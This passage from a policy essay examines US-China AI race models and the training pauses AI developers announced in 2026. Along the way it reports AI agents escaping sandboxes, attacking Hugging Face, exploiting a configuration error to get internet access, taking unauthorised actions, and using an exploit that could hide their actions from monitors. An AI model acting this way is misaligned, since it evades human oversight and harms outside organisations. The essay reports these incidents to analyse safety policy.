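κ*p*(1 − *p*) / (*p* + *B*/Π),

where κ is the strength of the contest (0.075 a month), Π is the prize and *B* is what each developer keeps whoever wins. Gan sets the prize at three times *B*. With two developers, and with the gain in a level race set at 100:

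| Lead (months) | Leader's chance of the prize | Leader's gain from a month | Follower's gain from a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 63% | 81 | 110 |
| 12 | 71% | 66 | 110 |
| 24 | 86% | 34 | 85 |

Compared with a level race, a seven-month lead reduces the leader's incentive to hurry by about a fifth and increases the follower's by a tenth. With a two-year lead, the follower has less incentive to hurry than in a level race. Stafford and colleagues find a similar pattern using quite different assumptions. Under these numbers, the leader's incentive changes much more than the follower's, which favours a wider lead. But the numbers are illustrative, and a commercial prize is a poor stand-in for what governments expect to win or lose.

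### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people race each other. In every round, each participant chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after the fifth had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

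A participant who won or tied could still suffer a setback. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on their group. Someone in the 60 per cent group who chose Unsafe half the time ran a 30 per cent risk.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

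Participants responded most clearly to their opponent's last choice. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing it too were about 84 per cent higher (a coefficient of 0.607, *p* = 0.002). Being ahead or behind had a smaller effect. When both had just played Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent (−0.296, *p* = 0.048). A participant who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it 43 per cent of the time when one step ahead and 57 per cent when one step behind.

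This effect is fragile. It is statistically significant only if the analysis accounts for each participant's first choice; otherwise, the coefficient is −0.238 (*p* = 0.113). It also reverses for participants who had just played Unsafe while their opponent played Safe. For them, each step of lead raised the odds of playing Unsafe again by about 19 per cent.

The paper's title claims more than this design can establish. Participants got ahead or fell behind through their own choices, not by assignment, and those inclined to play Unsafe tended to get ahead. The analysis also assumes that being a step ahead and being a step behind have equal and opposite effects, so it cannot separate the effect of a leader's calm from that of a follower's fear. All participants faced the same competition, so the experiment did not compare a close race with a looser one or with no race. A setback in the experiment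 hurt only the person who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone.

Even so, the result fits the models in which the follower takes the risks. It also complicates the buffer argument, because a larger US lead may make US companies more careful but Chinese companies less careful. The US would still gain some safety from a larger lead, because the follower would reach each dangerous level of capability later, when researchers may know better how to control it. But if an accident in China would harm Americans as much as one in the US, the added risk from Chinese companies would offset part of the benefit of greater caution in the US.

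The strong response to the opponent's last move suggests that Chinese caution could also depend on how US developers behave. If developers copy each other's conduct, restraint by the leader could make the follower more careful, whatever the gap between them, as long as the follower can see that restraint.

### When rivals hold back together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two self-interested companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh think their results for companies might also apply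 to the US and China.

The outcome depends on the danger of racing, which they summarise as an effective hazard λ:

| Effective hazard | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not a permanent race |

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, either outcome is stable. Two level companies that pace together earn 16 per cent more than two that race, but neither can bring this about on its own. In one example, a company with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader earns 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. These companies race because each expects the other to, even though both would prefer to slow down together.

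Fudenberg and Koh prove that a larger lead can make a leader race when it would otherwise have paused, but never the reverse. This is because a leader that pauses gets the follower's cooperation only after the follower has caught up. The larger the lead, the longer that takes and the more profit the leader gives up.

This is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues find, because the two models differ in how a lead benefits a company. In Armstrong's model, the only prize comes at the end of the race, so the leader can give up any advantage it doesn't need to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies profit from every month they are ahead, so they have reason to protect a large lead. Which model fits the US better depends on whether American companies and officials want to reach a particular point first or stay as far ahead as they can. Qian's interviews in Washington suggest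 that many want the latter.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, also consider races without a finish line, but expect a leader that is further ahead to have less reason to trade safety for speed. In their account, the leader's restraint does not depend on letting its rival catch up. Their view is therefore the better guide if the US intends to slow down while staying ahead, as Amodei proposes, while Fudenberg and Koh's is better if the aim is for both countries to settle at the same pace.

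Secrecy makes mutual restraint harder. Suppose companies see each other's models only when they are deployed, six months after development, and safety research advances at half the maximum speed. A company that secretly races for those six months gains three months of progress on a rival that kept its word. At a moderate hazard, restraint therefore fails once the delay before deployment is too long. At a low hazard it fails even with a short delay, and at a high enough hazard it holds however long the delay is.

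A longer release delay therefore hides how fast US companies are moving, a drawback that ChinaTalk's comparison leaves out. If the US wanted China to slow down as well, it would have to show that it wasn't secretly racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to show this, and such evaluators are also Amodei's first step. China could rely on them only if they reported something that Chinese officials could see and believe.

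This case for openness is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. In their model, teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to what a rival does later, so learning that a rival is close can only make them less careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can watch each other and punish cheating. Publishing capabilities may therefore do harm if there is no prospect of mutual restraint, but it may be what makes an agreement work.

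### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat safety purely as a cost. Askell and colleagues point out that customers may pay more for safer products and that accidents can bring lawsuits, regulation and a loss of reputation. They expect these incentives to be weaker for AI than for most products, partly because buyers have trouble judging how safe a complex model is. Some safety work also makes a model more useful, for example by making it follow instructions more reliably, and a company would do that work however close its rival was. A closer race should therefore mainly reduce precautions that customers cannot see or that protect people other than customers.

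Safety work can also encourage developers to go faster. In Gan's model, when every company must put 25 per cent of its compute into safety instead of 5 per cent, the companies respond by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. Stafford and colleagues find cases in which making a technology somewhat safer raises the overall risk, because countries then deploy versions they would otherwise have avoided.

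Many of the results are for two rivals, but several US companies compete with several Chinese ones. Where the number of competitors varies, having more of them usually increases the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with *e* = 1, µ = 1 and public capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five. In Gan's calibration, it is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five.

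Having more rivals also changes which lead matters. If each rival *i* is Δ<sub>*i*</sub> behind and has enmity *e*<sub>*i*</sub>, the smallest Δ<sub>*i*</sub>/*e*<sub>*i*</sub> limits the leader's safety. Suppose China is seven months behind with an enmity of 0.8, which allows 8.75 months of safety work, and an American rival is two months behind with an enmity of 0.5, which allows only four. Widening the lead over China would then not make the leader any safer, because the American rival would still limit it to four months of safety work.

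The models also don't cover a race in which the two sides disagree about who is ahead. In some, a competitor doesn't know how capable its rival is, but all of them measure capability on one scale, whereas the real lead depends on the task and the measure. American and Chinese officials could look at different measures and each conclude that their own country was losing. Both countries might then take the risks that Stafford and colleagues expect from a follower, even though neither was far behind.

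## The delays US developers took in 2026 and the rivals that limited them

A US company that slows down usually has an American competitor to worry about before a Chinese one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei writes that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei explains why he considers a six-week delay "very substantial".

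If "a few months" means three, six weeks is 46 per cent of the gap between US companies but only 12 to 23 per cent of the gap with China. Amodei is describing gaps that companies rarely exceed, so six weeks is usually a larger share of each gap.

A US developer's willingness to delay is limited by its lead over domestic rivals, which is smaller than the US lead over China that limits how long the country as a whole can safely delay. In late 2026 Anthropic ran a real risk of losing its place to Google. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing work on its next model.

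### Anthropic's lead condition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that ties the development of more capable models to safeguards. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to halt progress on new models if they outpaced its safety mechanisms, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, weakened that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. On that description, even a long lead over China would not be enough for Anthropic to pause if OpenAI or Google were close behind.

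Anthropic's stated reason, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes in part, concerns what happens when one developer pauses to add safety measures and others carry on. Roger Dearnaley, a reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gives a hypothetical example. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60 per cent chance when a competitor does, then stopping alone lowers the chance to 60 per cent, because the competitors continue.

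The benefit of staying in the race is smaller than it looks from these numbers, because Anthropic might not win. With a one-in-three chance of finishing first, it would raise the chance of a good outcome by about seven points, from 60 to 67 per cent. Amodei also concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. If that acceleration lowered every company's chance of producing a good outcome by seven points, it would cancel the gain from Anthropic's participation.

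*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay on the revision, says the change ended an experiment in self-government and left "no commitments, only statements of intent". The essay accepts that Anthropic had reserved the right to make the change, and says an open retreat is better than pretending the experiment was working. But it argues that even loosely binding commitments had been useful, as long as Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious matter.

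Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for the competition they now cite. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that he told Axios the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

The condition also lets the least careful competitor influence everyone else's precautions, since one such company close behind is enough to release Anthropic from pausing. Anthropic will rarely have a lead most people would call significant, going by Amodei's own account of the gaps. But it did delay some of its work in 2026 without a long lead.

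### What the companies delayed

The longest of these delays was to a finished model, Mythos. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held it back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

OpenAI slowed development after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Besides the attack, OpenAI cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its risk framework. It did not restart its largest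 planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Other research and work on customer products continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed. Even an 11-day pause can therefore be useful if the company has specific weaknesses to find.

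Outside evaluators also found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, discovered an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

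Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model. Customers therefore got an improved Astra at most about two months later than OpenAI had planned.

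Anthropic was the second of the leading companies to disclose a training pause, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). After its models took unauthorised actions, it stopped using higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

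Anthropic next delayed the pretraining of its upcoming model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted this delay. Amodei said the company needed the time mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it can better detect misuse.

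Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If these staff do not move back, their reassignment could slow capabilities progress for longer than the postponement itself. But Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay.

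Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models. The rule exempts safety work. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the rule, which Amodei calls an experiment.

| Company | What it delayed | Length | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
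| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | 4 months, February to June | Release delay |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | 2 weeks, disclosed in August | Development slowdown |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks in summer | Development slowdown |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Development slowdown |
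| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 followed by early December | Release delay |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks, to January | Development slowdown |
| Anthropic | Use of each new model in capabilities research | 14 days | Waiting period |

Anthropic told prospective investors in a filing of 26 October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches doubts how much the delay means, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. Anthropic also kept selling new models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk.

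Permanent safeguards may slow progress more than any of the short pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing work it monitors. If that applied to all its research, a fixed supply of chips would do about 17 per cent less work. Parrack's square-root rule implies that research would be about 9 per cent slower, a loss of about a month of progress every year. The actual loss is smaller because OpenAI does not monitor all its computing, but it continues as long as the monitoring does.

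### Whether China affected the decisions

OpenAI did not mention China or any competitor in its August and September posts. It justified the delays by the risk that its models would attack outsiders or help criminals do so. In its explanation of the September pause, it again discussed containment and security testing. Anthropic likewise attributed its summer pause to its agents' unauthorised actions.

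In his November essay, Amodei cites China as a reason not to stop AI development altogether. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," he writes. He compares the six-week postponement with the gap with China to show readers that six weeks is a real sacrifice, not to argue against the postponement.

China may also be an indirect reason for the postponement, because Anthropic wants to make its weights harder to steal. Suppose a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead, and the postponement delays progress by the full six weeks (1.4 months). The postponement would preserve more of the lead than it used up, on average, if it lowered the chance of a theft by more than 20 percentage points (1.4/7). If it delays progress by only three days, the threshold falls to 1.4 points.

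The timing of the pauses gives little sign that a narrow lead prevented caution. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training because their models had broken into other organisations' computers. They did so in the weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3, when American commentators were saying that the US lead had vanished. By the buffer argument, this was the worst time to slow down. But the pauses were short enough to fit into almost any lead, so they don't show what the companies would do if safety required a six-month pause.

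Anthropic announced its voluntary postponement in November, when Chinese companies seemed to be falling further behind. Dearnaley suspects a connection. He thinks US companies worried less about China once they had made distillation harder and begun to speed up their own research with AI. This would support the buffer claim, but he is guessing at the companies' motives. Amodei instead cites the need for better alignment and security, which would have grown with the models' abilities whatever China did.

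### How much progress the delays cost

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much two waiting periods would delay two AI milestones. The waiting periods are Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of all frontier companies. The first milestone is an AI as good at AI research as the best humans, which would fully automate that research. The second is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

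| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Longest delay as a share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 13% |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 71% |

Lifland's estimate for the six-week postponement of pretraining is much lower, at a delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, or about 1 per cent of the US lead.

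A six-week postponement can set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks because research continues in the meantime. Its engineers can keep improving their methods and use the chips that would have been pretraining the new model for other work. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Lifland thinks his project's model slightly underestimates the delay, but even twice his figure would be less than a week.

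Each waiting period also delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make research 25 per cent faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take 11.2 days with the new one, so researchers lose 2.8 days by waiting. If the new model would double their speed, they lose seven days. The waiting period therefore slows progress most when AI is contributing most to research, which may be why Lifland's estimates are larger for the later milestone.

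Häggström considers a 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that Anthropic would develop six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waiting periods would add up to 84 days, but if each new model made research 25 per cent faster, Anthropic would lose only about 17 days.

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he says the estimates for the 60 to 90-day period are highly uncertain. He also assumes that this longer period begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, assumptions he considers generous. If Congress acts later or exempts small improvements, companies will lose less time. His figures for the 14-day period assume that companies keep to it throughout the rapid advance that follows. Lifland wants much longer delays, and low estimates of what Amodei's measures achieve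 help his case, so estimates from someone who opposes pacing would be useful.

Even with these doubts, a seven-month lead over China is clearly longer than the delays of two weeks or a month from the measures Anthropic has adopted. The longer waiting period is a bigger decision, because a five-month delay would leave a lead of only two months if Chinese companies kept their pace, or 4.5 months if they were delayed by half as much.

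Amodei may still be right that six weeks is substantial for a company. Starting pretraining later may delay a product and lose customers, even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. However, a large index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy it, according to Tech Trenches.

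METR gives another reason to doubt that Anthropic is slowing down overall. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff at the company's invitation, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic would lose as much progress by stopping completely for six weeks as it would have lost in twelve weeks the year before. But it did not stop completely, and it could lose a few weeks and still advance much faster than in 2025.

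### Slowing down together

Anthropic imposes a 14-day period on itself but asks Congress to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone, roughly as one would expect if American rivals limit what it can do alone. The 14-day period would delay full automation of research by about two weeks, well within a lead of a few months. The longer period would delay it by about two months and cause further delay afterward, which could use up the whole lead.

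If several companies slow down together, they can continue until the nearest company outside the group draws level. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of one US rival, three months ahead of another and seven months ahead of China, and that everyone outside the group keeps going at the leader's former speed:

| Who stops | Months until an outsider draws level with the leader |
|---|---|
| The leader alone | 2 |
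| The leader and its nearest rival | 3 |
| All three US companies | 7 |

The first agreement adds only one month, while the second adds four. US developers therefore can't use much of their lead until the last serious competitor joins. That competitor also has the most to gain by refusing, because it could take first place while the others wait, as Google might if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to a long pause without it.

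In August 2026 US companies had no formal agreement of this kind. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the moment to a caution period in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He pointed to two arrangements that might have a similar effect. The White House planned to vet frontier models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry standards body to test them. Both would mainly delay releases, unless they also covered models that companies use internally.

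OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training at about the same time that summer, so each lost less ground to the other. If two companies both lose two weeks, their order does not change. But neither could be sure in advance that the other would slow down, and a company considering a six-month slowdown would want that assurance.

A private agreement between AI companies to slow down could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that jointly delay products or limit research could look like a cartel restricting supply, and a safety motive may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court held that a group cannot justify a restraint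 by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

An agreement on how to test models would be easier to defend than one on how fast to improve them, since it would leave companies free to compete. A company can also slow down by itself and hope that others follow, as Anthropic is doing with its waiting period, an approach Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The approach is likely to work less well for slowdowns, because rivals can copy a test or a monitoring system with moderate effort, but copying a long delay means giving up the chance to overtake.

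A law avoids the antitrust problem because companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing among themselves. It would also bind the last competitor, as Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November California unveiled proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan updated her FRONTIER Act to cover catastrophic risks from recursive self-improvement.

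Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects established companies to shape the rules and keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker. A waiting period for frontier models only would spare most newcomers, but it would also reduce the pressure on the leaders to outdo each other. Anthropic and OpenAI could profit from that even if the rule made everyone safer.

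Companies would also need a common measure of speed. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research, because judging whether a model is safe enough is contentious. According to *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, which measures how poorly they predict text. Falling perplexity would show that pretraining was still producing better models, but it might not reflect gains from reinforcement learning.

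Outsiders could check a waiting period more easily than they could judge a model's safety, provided they could see when training finished and what the model did afterwards. They would still have to decide which work counts as safety research. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides this for itself. If US companies used different definitions, one could keep improving its models during the waiting period while its rivals held back.

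## Open Chinese models and the decision to release a US model

Holding a model back protects the public only while nobody else offers the same abilities. Once people can download an equally capable Chinese model, a US company may seem to gain nothing by withholding its own, but the US model may still be more dangerous, or dangerous in a different way.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given support to both positions. Anthropic warns in its scaling policy, quoted by Axios, that pausing alone "could result in a world that is less safe". Yet Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic was still restricting Claude Mythos Preview in November 2026, three months after a Chinese company had released an open-weight model with some similar hacking abilities. OpenAI's risk framework lets it change its safeguards when a rival releases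 a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. But when OpenAI explained its training pause in August 2026, it cited the growing risks of developing and testing models internally, which a rival's release does not reduce.

### What a rival's release changes

*Marginal risk* is the harm a release would add to what existing tools make possible. Suppose criminals using the best open model carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year. If a US company releases an equally capable model and the number rises to 102, the marginal risk is two attacks a year. Withholding the US model would prevent only those two, because most people who would misuse it already have something as good.

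The number is unlikely to be zero, since a hosted service is easier to use than a model as large as Kimi K3, which needs racks of specialised computers. But few criminals would choose the US model to save money. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A more capable US model might raise the number of attacks from 100 to 150 by breaking into systems the open model can't. The company can't learn anything about those extra 50 attacks from the open model. The security firm Irregular found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The tests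 were not identical, but the difference is large enough that GLM-5.3's availability is a poor argument for releasing Astra without safeguards.

A model can also do harm before its developer releases it, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The availability of a free Chinese model does not make such an escape less likely or less damaging, and the Chinese model may escape too. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of an AISI test environment, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites.

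Estimates of marginal risk also depend on which existing models a new release is compared with. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company removed hacking-related material from the training data. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores.

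Moonshot's standard is weaker than it sounds if the frontier includes models that only approved organisations can use. An open model slightly below Mythos Preview would not extend the frontier, but it would give criminals new abilities. A better baseline is the best model that attackers can already get.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the concept of marginal risk to the company's own safeguards. It covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it opens a new route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

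If another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It sets itself four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
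- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

Under OpenAI's framework, a rival's release can change the safeguards required for OpenAI's own model, but not the model's danger rating. For biological weapons, for example, the framework compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, so better open models do not affect the rating.

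Critics of the framework singled out this clause when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). The last condition, which OpenAI presents as a guard against a race to the bottom, is easy to meet when the rival's model is open. Anyone who has the weights can strip out the safeguards, so almost any safeguard on a hosted model is more protective. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests.

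That leaves OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk as the main restraint. Small increases can also add up. If ten developers each raised the risk by 2 per cent and each thought this too small to matter, the total risk would rise by 22 per cent.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. Its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI says it will publish its reasoning for major deployments, though it may redact or summarise this where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property.

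The clause also isn't limited to safeguards for released models, so read literally, it might let OpenAI relax its internal controls because a rival had weak ones. The condition about overall risk should rule this out, since a rival's carelessness doesn't make an accident at OpenAI less likely. The framework also requires safeguards on Critical models during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

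OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause. Its August 2026 post, published days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, did not announce one and made safeguards stricter. For example, OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, not only in training and tests.

The April 2025 text appears to have remained in force through the summer. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called it the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. That month it also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California and European law. The newer document has no clause about rivals' safeguards, so an adjustment under the April 2025 text would not automatically change what OpenAI has told regulators it will do.

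OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's post the same day did not mention the clause. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, it still linked to the April 2025 update.

### How long safeguards protect the public

The best argument that the gap does matter concerns misuse. A US company can train its model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its users, ban some of them and withdraw the model. Criminals can avoid all of these measures once they can download an equivalent model, so a smaller gap shortens the time for which the safeguards work. Criminals do use open models. Ding and Anderson cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

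AISI calls this interval "preparation time" for defenders. In July 2026 it estimated that defenders had four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes AISI's method.

AISI gave the models 70 separate hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest needed general technical knowledge and the hardest needed ten years' experience in security. The models also attacked simulated networks. Each model made ten attempts at the main attack, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then looked for the closed US model with the most similar results and counted the months between releases.

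| Open model | Test | Comparable US model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Separate tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Network attack | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |

The headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap is for GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI had tested. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it had few of them. It also could not tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not carry out a long plan. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there does not guarantee success against a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real gap may be slightly shorter.

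The biggest limitation is that the models GLM-5.2 matched were from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

### What a three-month head start is worth

Suppose a US company has a model that is good at finding software flaws, and an open equivalent will appear in six months. The company gives the model only to selected defenders for three months, then releases it to everyone with safeguards that stop 90 per cent of misuse. The defenders' software has 600 flaws the model can find, and they fix 100 a month. They fix 300 before the general release and all 600 by the time the open model arrives.

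If the company had released the model to everyone at once, the defenders would have worked just as fast, but attackers could have started searching on the first day. The difference can be measured in flaw-months. One flaw that stays open for a month counts as 1 if attackers have the open model, 0.1 if they have only the safeguarded one, and 0 if they have neither. With repairs made at the end of each month, the totals are:

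| Months until the open equivalent | General release at once | Three-month limited release first | Exposure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 210 | 60 | 150 |
| 4 | 480 | 330 | 150 |
| 2 | 1,110 | 1,000 | 110 |
| 0 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 0 |

A limited release avoids the same amount of exposure whether the gap is four months or six. But the shorter gap leaves the defenders with 200 unfixed flaws when the open model arrives, so total exposure is much higher under either policy. The defenders would gain more from starting earlier or working faster than from a longer limited release. They would also have more time if the delay slowed Chinese companies down.

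The example assumes that everyone who needs to fix a flaw has access. But if half of the flaws are in software whose makers must wait for the general release, and each half of the industry fixes 50 flaws a month, the excluded makers still have 150 flaws when the open model arrives after six months. Total exposure is then 405 flaw-months, nearly twice as much as if the company had released the model to everyone at once.

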